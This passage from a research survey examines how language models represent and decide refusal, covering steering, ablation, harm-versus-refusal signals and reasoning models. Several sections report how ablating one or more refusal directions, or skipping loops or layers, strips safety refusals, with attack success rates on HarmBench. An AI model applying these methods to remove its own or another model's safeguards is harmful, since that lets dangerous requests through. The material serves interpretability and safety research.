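The studies so far treat refusal as a response to harm, but models also refuse for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts eleven categories of refusal into four groups. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model cannot do, including requests that treat it as a person with a body. Two concern requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and one concerns harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each category, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not.

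In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the refusal directions for different categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with typical values between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences. The safety categories formed one cluster, and the categories about ability and missing information another.

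Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect on a balanced test set, on which each unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. At the strengths the researchers chose, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. In other models, the one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised the rates only to 65% and 70% in Llama 3 8B and left them near 50% in an older 7B Qwen model. The comparison also can't show which direction is more selective when a model refuses nearly everything. The directions are easier to tell apart at moderate strengths.

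The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the reasons the model gave. Gemma attributed all 25 sampled refusals to its own limitations when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, but cited safety or ethics in 88% of refusals when steered along the crime direction. The contrast was weaker in Qwen, which cited safety under most directions. To check whether topic was responsible, the researchers rewrote the safety prompts to keep their subjects but ask for something beyond the model's abilities. A direction built from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect.

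The ablation results were less uniform. In Gemma, ablating a direction from any single category reversed at most 14% of refusals in a pool drawn from all eleven categories, while the best direction built from a mixture of categories reversed 81%. The researchers infer that the categories share a common core that no single category captures well. But a direction built from 32 hand-picked prompts in one dataset reversed 76%, while the category direction from that same dataset reversed only 2%. The choice of prompts evidently matters a great deal, so poor transfer between categories is weak evidence that each has its own mechanism.

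Ablating one effective safety direction removed most of Gemma's safety refusals but a smaller share of its refusals about ability and missing information. Gemma had originally refused every prompt in this test. After ablation, it refused at most 15% of prompts in each safety category and 4% in the over-refusal category, but between 34% and 45% in the four categories about ability and missing information.

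### What cosine similarity says about shared mechanisms

In a space with thousands of dimensions, low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two directions represent different things, though researchers often cite it. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 3,584, the standard deviation is 0.017, so about 95% of random pairs lie within 2 degrees of a right angle.

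In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) controlled refusal by rotating activations, which changes their direction but not their length. They learned the rotations without using any refusal direction. In a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model, the learned rotations moved activations in directions far from the difference in means. The team did not conclude from this that refusal extends beyond a single direction, because the model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two directions chosen independently in that space would be nearly orthogonal. They point out that a proper test would force the rotation toward the refusal direction and measure how much control is lost.

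Moderate similarity can also be misleading. The harmless prompts for ten of the eleven refusal categories came from the same pool, so those categories' directions start from almost the same point. If the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts were equally far from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions, both starting at the harmless corner, would meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine would be 0.5 even though the two kinds of refusal were no closer to each other than to harmless prompts. The typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 therefore do not establish a common refusal signal. The cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and crime is much harder to explain this way.

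*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* gives a cleaner comparison because it uses matched controls for each kind of refusal. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set on a common topic. One prompt in each set asks about something the model cannot know, one asks for something unsafe, and the other two are answerable versions of these. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Removing the part common to both directions left a component specific to each kind, with 0.32 to 0.39 of the full direction's length, or 10% to 15% of its squared length.

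The part specific to each kind of refusal carries usable information. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to separate refusals from their controls. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. If both kinds of refusal differed from their controls only along one common direction, the probes should have transferred about equally well both ways.

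Wrongful refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals) appear to occupy even more directions than refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in a model's activations, and found that over-refusals needed substantially more. But this variance includes every difference between prompts, such as subject matter, so the count is an upper limit on how many directions concern refusal itself.

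A direction's effect on behaviour is not enough to determine what it represents. In tests on two models and five traits, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many geometrically distinct vectors have practically the same effect on a model's output. If a component has no effect on later layers, adding it to a steering vector produces a different vector that steers the model in the same way. A second direction that controls refusal is therefore unsurprising unless its effects differ from those of the first.

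### Counting the dimensions needed for control

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, set the geometry aside and counted how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. They extracted k directions at once, steered along all of them or ablated all of them, and scored the share of replies that showed the intended behaviour and were also coherent. Call that score S(k), with one version for steering and one for ablation. Refusal has steering dimensionality t if both versions satisfy two conditions:

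S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k below t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k of t or more

Control should improve, or at least not get worse, as k increases to t, and then level off. The score also has to level off at a high value, because a set of directions that never works would produce a flat score too.

Wang and colleagues tested sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing two kinds of refusal. Safety refusal is the trained response to harmful requests, and they extracted its directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Instructed refusal occurs when a prompt tells the model to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. They extracted its directions by contrasting a reply that refused with a reply that helped for each of 200 harmless questions.

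Safety refusal had a steering dimensionality of one in both Qwen and Llama. A single direction induced refusal of harmless requests almost as well as five did, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, even when the prompt explicitly told the model to refuse them. The particular direction mattered little, since all three extraction methods gave workable directions for Qwen and two of them did for Llama.

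Instructed refusal was hard to control even with five directions. In Llama, steering improved with up to about three directions, but ablation had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed the model's behaviour but also made many replies incoherent. Ablating the safety directions instead barely reduced instructed refusal in either model. This fits the earlier observation by Arditi and colleagues that ablated Llama 2 models still declined many harmful requests when their system prompt told them to.

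With one direction, the steering score is already near its maximum, so adding more could barely raise it. A steering dimensionality of one therefore doesn't show how many other directions carry refusal signals. The failure with instructed refusal may be partly due to where the directions were found. Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from the end of a request, just before the model replies, but took the instructed-refusal directions from the end of a finished reply. A direction that distinguishes refusals already written may have little to do with the decision to write one. Five dimensions were not enough with these methods, but a better search might succeed with fewer.

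The count also depends on the kind of intervention. Bunin and colleagues varied the number of dimensions n in which their rotation could act. The rotation has the form

h → h + B(Q − I)Bᵀh

where the n columns of B are directions at right angles to one another, Q rotates activations among them, and I is the identity matrix. In the DeepSeek model, n = 2 had almost no effect on how harmful a judge rated the replies. The effect levelled off at about 20 to 35 dimensions, still less than 1% of the space. Yet the single direction from Wollschläger and colleagues' search did almost as well in the same model, raising the average rating from 2.62 to 3.55 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.67 for the rotation. A rotation cannot simply push an activation farther along one line, so it needs more dimensions to achieve a similar change.

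### Removing several directions at once

If refusal has backup directions, ablating several directions should remove more of it than ablating one. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, tested this on eight models. They used a self-organising map to place 16 points among the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts. This algorithm spreads a grid of points over the data so that neighbouring points in the grid cover neighbouring regions. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gave 16 candidate directions. With one point, the method would reduce to the ordinary difference in means. An automated search then chose two to seven of the candidates to ablate together.

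The resulting directions were often closely aligned, unlike the perpendicular ones in a concept cone. The table gives attack success rates on 159 HarmBench requests for six of the models. The first column shows the rates for the ordinary difference in means.

| Model | One direction | Two | Four | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 8% | 46% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 82% | 86% | 88% |
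| Qwen 14B | 75% | 75% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B with a defence | 5% | 16% | 21% | 18% |

In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, most of the gain in success rate came with the second direction, while in Llama 2 the rate kept rising through the seventh. The rate never exceeded 26% in the defended Mistral model, which its developers had trained to divert its activations when it processes harmful content.

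Part of the improvement comes from a weak single-direction baseline. Piras and colleagues report 15% for a single direction in Llama 3 8B, while Wollschläger and colleagues report 80% for a difference in means in the same model, using other prompts, another benchmark and another judge. A well-chosen single direction might have closed much of the gap. The comparison also favored the larger sets, because the search tried up to 512 combinations, while the single direction came from one average. Piras and colleagues ran each model with its default system prompt, so some of Llama 2's persistent refusals may be due to that prompt.

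In Llama 2 7B, ablating seven directions cut the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations from 8.82 to 2.18, as one would expect if the extra directions carried information about harm. The spread among harmful prompts also fell, from 5.85 to 1.25, but this is weaker evidence because removing dimensions in which harmful prompts vary is bound to reduce their spread.

### A toy model in which the counts differ

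Small changes to the earlier two-coordinate example make the three counts differ. Each activation now has three coordinates, a, b and c. Coordinate a records signs of violence and b records signs of fraud, and the model refuses when either exceeds 3. Coordinate c affects only the reason the model gives for refusing. A harmless request sits at (0, 0, 0), a violent one at (8, 0, 2) and a fraudulent one at (0, 8, −2).

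The a and b axes span a two-dimensional cone of directions that induce refusal. Adding 5 units along any direction between them raises at least one of the two coordinates above 3.

One direction is enough to control whether the model refuses. Adding the direction (1, 1, 0) four times moves the harmless request to (4, 4, 0), and the model refuses it. Subtracting it six times moves the violent request to (2, −6, 2) and the fraudulent one to (−6, 2, −2), and the model complies with both.

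A probe could read signs of violence from direction a, signs of fraud from direction b, and the reason for the refusal from direction c. Steering along c would change what the model says when it refuses, but not whether it refuses.

Removing both refusals by ablation requires ablating two directions. Ablating a removes only the refusal of the violent request, and ablating b only that of the fraudulent one. Ablating (1, 1, 0) fails on both because it moves their activations to (4, −4, 2) and (−4, 4, −2), each of which still has a coordinate above 3. No other single direction works for both requests. Steering succeeds where ablation fails because it can push an activation as far as necessary, while ablation stops once the component along the chosen direction is zero.

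Under the earlier rule, where the model refused when a + b exceeded 5, ablating (1, 1, 0) would have been enough for both requests. The number of directions that must be removed therefore depends on how the model combines its signals, which can't be determined from the angles between directions or the size of a cone. In most of the models here, ordinary safety refusals behave much like the sum rule, since ablating one well-chosen direction removes most of them. Different kinds of refusal, taken together, seem to behave more like the rule with separate thresholds. After the safety direction was removed, Gemma still refused a third or more of the incomplete and unanswerable requests, and Llama and Qwen could still refuse on instruction.

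## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate signals

Researchers usually find the refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the comparison mixes whether a request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse it. If a model represents these two properties separately, its activations contain two boundaries, one between requests it represents as harmful and those it represents as harmless, and one between refusing and complying. A request could then lie on the harmful side of the first boundary and the compliant side of the second.

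### Requests on which harm and refusal disagree

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected requests that a model handled wrongly (harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused), along with requests it handled correctly. All were direct requests without jailbreaks.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template markers that end the user's turn. The model has processed the full instruction by either point. They became interested in the markers because removing them made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal forms while the model processes the markers.

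At each layer, the ordinary cases gave two reference clusters. The question was which cluster the wrongly handled requests fell closer to.

| Request | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

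At the end of the instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the prompt, they group by whether the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examines the neighbouring tokens. The last token of the instruction was the only one where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused both grouped by harmfulness in every model.

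The team acknowledges that clustering alone leaves another explanation open. Activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harm, but wrongly, so that the model answers a harmful request because it represents the request as harmless. A harmfulness direction found at the end of the instruction may partly reflect which words harmful requests tend to end with, because the instruction's last token differs from request to request, while the template's last token is always the same.

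### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so the two can't be distinguished by their effect on refusal rates.

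The reply-inversion test can distinguish a direction that represents harm from one that merely produces refusals. Each request is followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmful request is therefore a word that usually begins a helpful reply, while the correct answer for a harmless one is a word that suits a refusal. A direction that represents harm should push the answer toward "Certainly", and a direction that only produces refusals should push it toward "No".

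Zhao and colleagues illustrate the result with two requests, where the model answers "Certainly" if a request is harmful and "No" if it is safe. The model normally answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The model normally answered "Certainly" for a request about making a bomb. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction did too, even though "No" meant calling the bomb request safe.

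The changes under harmfulness steering are stronger evidence than the results of refusal steering. When refusal steering leaves the cake answer at "No", the model may still represent the request as harmless, or the steering may be forcing the word "No" regardless of what the model represents. The bomb example suggests that this forcing happens.

The test has only partly replicated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But a stricter version for Llama compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. In that version, the harm direction reversed no judgments and pushed answers toward "safe".

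When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, refusals disappeared but the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. They also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster it falls into. On harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted because they were worded persuasively, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2 must therefore have represented at least some of those requests as harmful.

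*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) finds the same order of events in medical requests, using a method that puts a model's internal state into words as it reads and writes. Concern about safety appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and none of the 20 harmless ones. It also appeared in the six harmful requests that the model answered. Explicit refusal mostly appeared only once the model began its reply. The numbers are small, but the six answered requests matter most because they crossed the harm boundary without crossing the refusal boundary.

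### What the refusal decision reads

If the harm and refusal signals are separate, some part of the network must pass information from one to the other. Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of what a model represents about right and wrong reaches the refusal decision. The study covers OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and focuses on the decision token, the template token where the prompt ends and the reply begins.

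Activations at this token vary in surprisingly few ways. The measure is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal component. If the variance is spread evenly over n components, the ratio is n, and if one component dominates, it is close to 1. At the decision token, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo, 8.6 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 12.8 in GPT-OSS. At tokens within the text, it was above 33 in all three models with a reported value. These figures include all variation at the token, so they do not give the number of refusal directions.

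At the same token, Reblitz-Richardson computed a moral-judgment direction, the difference between average activations before an approving verdict and before a disapproving one. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The OLMo and Llama values show no detectable overlap, as would be expected of two unrelated directions. They are not evidence of active separation, as Reblitz-Richardson claims, because in a space of about 15 effective dimensions, roughly three in ten random pairs of directions have a cosine closer to zero than 0.10.

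Ablation is more informative. Removing OLMo's refusal direction cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed its accuracy on moral judgments, which fell from 75% to 73%. In Llama, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Llama's refusals and moral judgments were the most entangled of the three models, even though its cosine was the smallest.

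The main experiment used OLMo and 42 pairs of closely matched requests whose members called for opposite judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the internal signal from one request into the run for the other, then measured how far the activation moved along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction. The copied part covered only the k leading directions of a moral subspace, a set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. The results are fractions of the effect of copying everything:

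| Moral directions copied (k) | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Judgment kept drawing on more moral content as the number of directions (k) increased, while refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, more than all sixteen moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and do not use most of the moral content the model represents.

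This conclusion is tentative even for OLMo. One test of the difference between refusal and judgment gave a 95% interval that included zero, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a graded set, which makes it an odd model for studying refusal. In Llama, by contrast, the moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while a single harm direction carried only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Qwen's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs to settle the question.

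The effect of copying in content also depended on the layer. In Llama, harmless content weakened the refusal signal at earlier layers but did not reliably do so at layer 16, although harmful content strengthened the signal there. Refusal seems to have been settled by layer 16, so a researcher who tried to make the request look harmless at that layer would find the boundary very hard to cross.

### Models that repeat the same layers

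A recurrent-depth model offers another way to separate the two signals. It applies one block of layers several times, feeding the output back in:

h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)

Here x is the input, h_k is the internal state after k loops, and f is the block. An operator can run fewer loops to save money, and the model then answers from whatever state it has reached. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test which signal appears first, mainly in Ouro models, which were trained to run four loops.

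After each loop, the team trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts and computed a refusal direction. They scored the probe by AUC (also called AUROC), where 1 is perfect, and compared the refusal direction with the one at full depth. The refusal gap in the table is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Model | Probe AUC, one loop | Probe AUC, four loops | Cosine of one-loop and four-loop refusal directions | Refusal gap, one loop | Refusal gap, four loops |
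|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.412 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.486 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

One loop was enough to make harm almost fully readable, but the models refused much less selectively than at full depth. The team removed broken replies before scoring, so incoherent output does not explain the difference. Refusal was also less selective with two loops instead of four, a setting an operator might well choose. At that setting, Ouro 1.4B Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics, but its harmful compliance rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

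Azizi and colleagues attribute this to the refusal direction not having settled after one loop. The 2.6B model fits this explanation, since its direction had settled furthest and it kept the most of its refusal gap. The two smaller models don't fit it, because Ouro 1.4B had the lower cosine of the two but kept more of its gap.

Interventions support the explanation in some models more than others. At full depth, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro 1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in its Thinking version and from 95% to 89% in the 2.6B model. In Ouro 1.4B Thinking, adding the direction after one loop raised refusals from 32% to 91% for harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% for harmless ones. In the other two models, it raised both by similar amounts, so refusal returned but did not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

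A change in training tested this more directly. Ordinary safety training uses only the output of the last loop, so the refusal direction doesn't have to exist earlier. Training Ouro 1.4B at randomly chosen depths instead produced an average refusal gap of 0.43 after one loop over three training runs, compared with 0.07 for ordinary safety training. Both versions refused nearly all harmful prompts after one loop, but the one with ordinary training also refused most harmless prompts.

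Reducing computation can weaken other abilities more than refusal. When Azizi and colleagues deleted two of the 28 layers of Qwen3 1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its mathematical ability. Still, ordinary models can also recognise harm without refusing. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied versions of Llama 3 8B that skip some layers to save computation. By layer 16, a probe at the last token of the prompt could detect harm with an AUC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts lay on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 and still received harmful answers.

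A single layer after that point could determine whether the model refused. Skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 other refusals unchanged. In a separate test, restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 22%, but restoring layer 32 made no difference. The probe result also weakens the contrast between token positions, because activations at the end of the prompt still contain information about harm even if they group mainly by behaviour.

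### Where reasoning models decide

In an ordinary chat model, the decision whether to refuse has to be in place by the time the reply starts, so the last token of the prompt is a natural place to look for the refusal boundary. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought after that token, and the chain can still change the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the chain roughly halved the average standard deviation of a prompt's compliance scores in two distilled DeepSeek models, from 0.21 to 0.11 and from 0.23 to 0.12. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

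To find where in the chain the decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues split each chain into sentences. They gave the model the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on, and had it write ten new endings from each starting point. The decision is still open if only some of the endings are refusals, and settled if all or none are. They ran this on 32 prompts per model for which different chains led to different outcomes.

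Disagreement fell sharply near the start in the distilled Llama model, often after a single sentence, but declined gradually over the whole chain in GPT-OSS-20B. The two similar openings mentioned earlier, with average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, had much the same effect in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher (1.00 and 0.13). The team suggests that distilled models copy the form of their teacher's deliberation without all of its function. However, the Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size, so distillation may not be the cause. Because the team chose prompts whose outcomes varied, the results do not apply to requests that a model always refuses.

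Refusal directions computed at the end of the prompt generally had low cosine similarity with those computed from the chain of thought. On prompts that all four models normally refused, ablating the chain-of-thought direction raised the distilled Llama's average compliance score to 0.89, while ablating the end-of-prompt direction raised it only to 0.29. In the other three models, ablating the end-of-prompt direction raised compliance slightly more.

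Even measurements at a late token position can mislead. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, a refusal probe gave scores as high as those of well-aligned models throughout the thinking, but the scores dropped over the last few tokens before the reply. A measurement taken mid-reasoning would place these models well inside the refusing side, even though they would then comply. Reblitz-Richardson found that inserted reasoning could change GPT-OSS-20B's decision in either direction. Reasoning that incriminated the user turned seven of seven harmless requests into refusals, and reasoning that excused the user turned six of ten refusals into compliance (five of ten when repeated).

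### Which boundary a thickness measurement describes

A small extension of the earlier logistic model shows how the choice of position affects the result. Let m be the strength of the harm signal at the end of the instruction, and let s be the refusal signal at the decision token:

s = g·m + b

P(refuse) = σ(k(s − s₀))

The gain g sets how strongly the harm signal m affects the refusal signal s, and b stands for everything else that affects the decision. With g = 0.5, k = 2, s₀ = 3 and b = 0, steering s directly gives a 10–90% width of 2.2 units, while steering m gives 4.4 units because only half of each change in m reaches s. Both are widths of the refusal boundary, not of the boundary between harmful and harmless.

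Now suppose the model represents a request as harmful whenever m exceeds 6, and a request has m = 8. The model refuses it 88% of the time. If some other feature of the prompt lowers b to −2, refusal drops to 12%. The request is still just as far inside the harmful region, so a probe for harm would give the same reading. The refusal boundary has moved from m = 6 to m = 10, but its thickness has not changed.

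An accurate probe therefore doesn't show how sharply a model switches to refusing. The thickness of the harm boundary also has to be measured separately. A graded reply-inversion test could do this by plotting the probability of "Certainly" against the strength of steering along the harmfulness direction.

In a reasoning model, a boundary can look gradual at one token and sharp at a later one. For one prompt about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought with the distilled Llama model and sampled ten replies from each. The model refused in every reply from three of the chains and complied in every reply from the other two. At the end of the prompt, before any chain of thought, the model therefore has about a 60% chance of refusing, which would put the request near the middle of a thick boundary, but after any one of these chains it either always refuses or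 always complies.

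## How abruptly models switch between answering and refusing

As an activation moves toward the refusal boundary, the probability of refusal might change steadily, or it might barely change until the activation is close and then change within a short distance. Experiments on ordinary text favour the second pattern. Experiments on refusal itself are harder to interpret because nearly all of them report averages over many requests.

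### Flat stretches and jumps in ordinary text

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the activation of each prompt's last token after the first layer. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, replaced A with a point on the straight line from A to B, and let the remaining layers process it. If F(X) is the last layer's output when X takes the place of A, the change in output is

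d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the model processes B instead of A. The team computed d at 50 values of α and divided each result by d(1), so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

If the output changed in proportion to the activation, the curve would be a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, it was nearly straight for two similar prompts, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. Janiak and colleagues infer that activation space contains stable regions where the output hardly changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

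The softmax at the end of the network cannot explain the jump. It would turn even a steadily changing score into an S-shaped probability, but d(α) comes from the vector before the softmax. The difference between the scores of the two prompts' top predictions, also taken before the softmax, followed a similar curve.

To test the effect of model size, the team used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models, both from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2 family and from 1 to 7 billion in the OLMo family. The median curve could steepen without any individual curve getting steeper, if the jumps occurred at more similar values of α. The team therefore also measured the maximum slope of each curve, which doesn't depend on where the jump occurs, and found that it rose with size too.

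Training also made the curves steeper. They were close to straight in randomly initialised models, and the steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo 1B than in OLMo 7B. Two-dimensional maps of the space around three activations changed during training from smooth gradients to distinct regions with increasingly sharp borders.

### How far this carries over to refusal

These experiments used ordinary text and measured changes in the output, not refusals. Most also changed activations after the first layer, whereas refusal directions usually come from the middle of the network. When Janiak and colleagues intervened after the seventh of 28 layers in Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. If the jump builds up over the layers after an intervention, intervening in the middle of the network should make it more gradual.

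The slopes also do not measure the boundary's thickness in fixed units, because α is a fraction of the distance between A and B. If larger models place unrelated prompts farther apart, their curves will be steeper even if the boundary is just as thick.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat stretches in six models, including Gemma 2 9B, so the exception may depend on the version or the method. They rotated activations toward a chosen direction at an early layer and recorded the smallest angle at which the output changed by more than a set amount. This angle marks the edge of the flat stretch but doesn't measure how quickly the output changes beyond it.

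The edge was slightly closer along directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than along mixtures of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the edge's shape with an exponent p, which is 2 if only the size of the push matters and larger if the model is especially sensitive to the separate concepts. They measured p at about 2.3. If the model is equally sensitive to two concepts, a push along an even mixture of them must therefore be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along either one, or about 5% larger, to reach the edge. They did not test refusal, but if it behaves like these concepts, the edge will be only slightly closer along the refusal direction than along mixtures that include it.

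Finlayson and colleagues found ridges between natural activations in the middle of the network. Artificial activations with the same averages and variances generally lay in a common basin, with no ridge between them. Ridge height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher in every model tested. Sudden changes in output therefore also occur beyond the first layer, although these measurements, too, come mostly from ordinary text.

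### Refusal rate against steering strength

For refusal, the usual evidence is a curve of refusal rate against steering strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* plots this curve for Gemma 2 9B along each of eleven refusal directions, at strengths of 10, 30, 60 and 100. Refusals of harmless requests rose steeply along the directions for safety and content policy, and more gradually along those for missing information and the model's limitations. At a strength of 60, steering along the crime direction made Gemma refuse every harmless request, while steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%.

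Refusals may rise gradually along a direction because it crosses the same boundary at a slant, not because the boundary is thicker there. If the boundary is flat and the crime direction meets it at a right angle, a push along another direction has to be longer by a factor of one over the cosine between the two directions to reach the same refusal rate. The crime direction made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless requests at a strength of 30, so a direction with a cosine of 0.5 should reach that rate at 60. The table compares this prediction with the measured curves, interpolated linearly between the tested strengths.

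| Direction | Cosine with crime direction | Predicted strength for 66% refusal | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | (reference) | 30 |
| General safety | 0.89 | 34 | 38 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 38 | 24 |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 0.72 | 42 | 31 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.57 | 52 | 55 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 | 63 | 57 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 0.41 | 73 | 60 |
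| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 75 | 79 |

Two directions reached 66% much sooner than predicted, and the direction for requests that treat the model as human reached it somewhat sooner. The three directions not in the table came within about 6 units of their predictions. This check is rough because each curve has only four strengths, but it suggests that the angle accounts for much of the difference between the steep and gradual curves.

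The curves are less reliable at low steering strengths. Both refusal rates should start at 50% without steering, but at a strength of 10, Gemma refused 20% to 29% of the harmless requests and 89% to 97% of the harmful ones. A small push toward refusal should not halve refusals of harmless requests, so the baseline and the steered results may not come from comparable tests. The figures for Llama 3 8B have a similar problem, with unsteered refusal rates of 44% and 26% instead of 50%.

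Llama's curves still start flat. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed up to a strength of 0.5, rose to between 46% and 60% at a strength of 1, and reached at least 88% at 2.5 for every direction except the one for incomplete requests. These strengths cannot be compared with Gemma's because activations differ in length between models.

In both models, steering was most selective at low to moderate strengths. When steered along the crime direction at a strength of 10, Gemma refused 95% of harmful requests and 22% of harmless ones, but at strengths of 60 and above it refused every request.

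### What happens when the push is too strong

A refusal curve can also fall after rising. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many components, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each model, the team picked one feature that was active during a refusal and added its direction at every token after the first.

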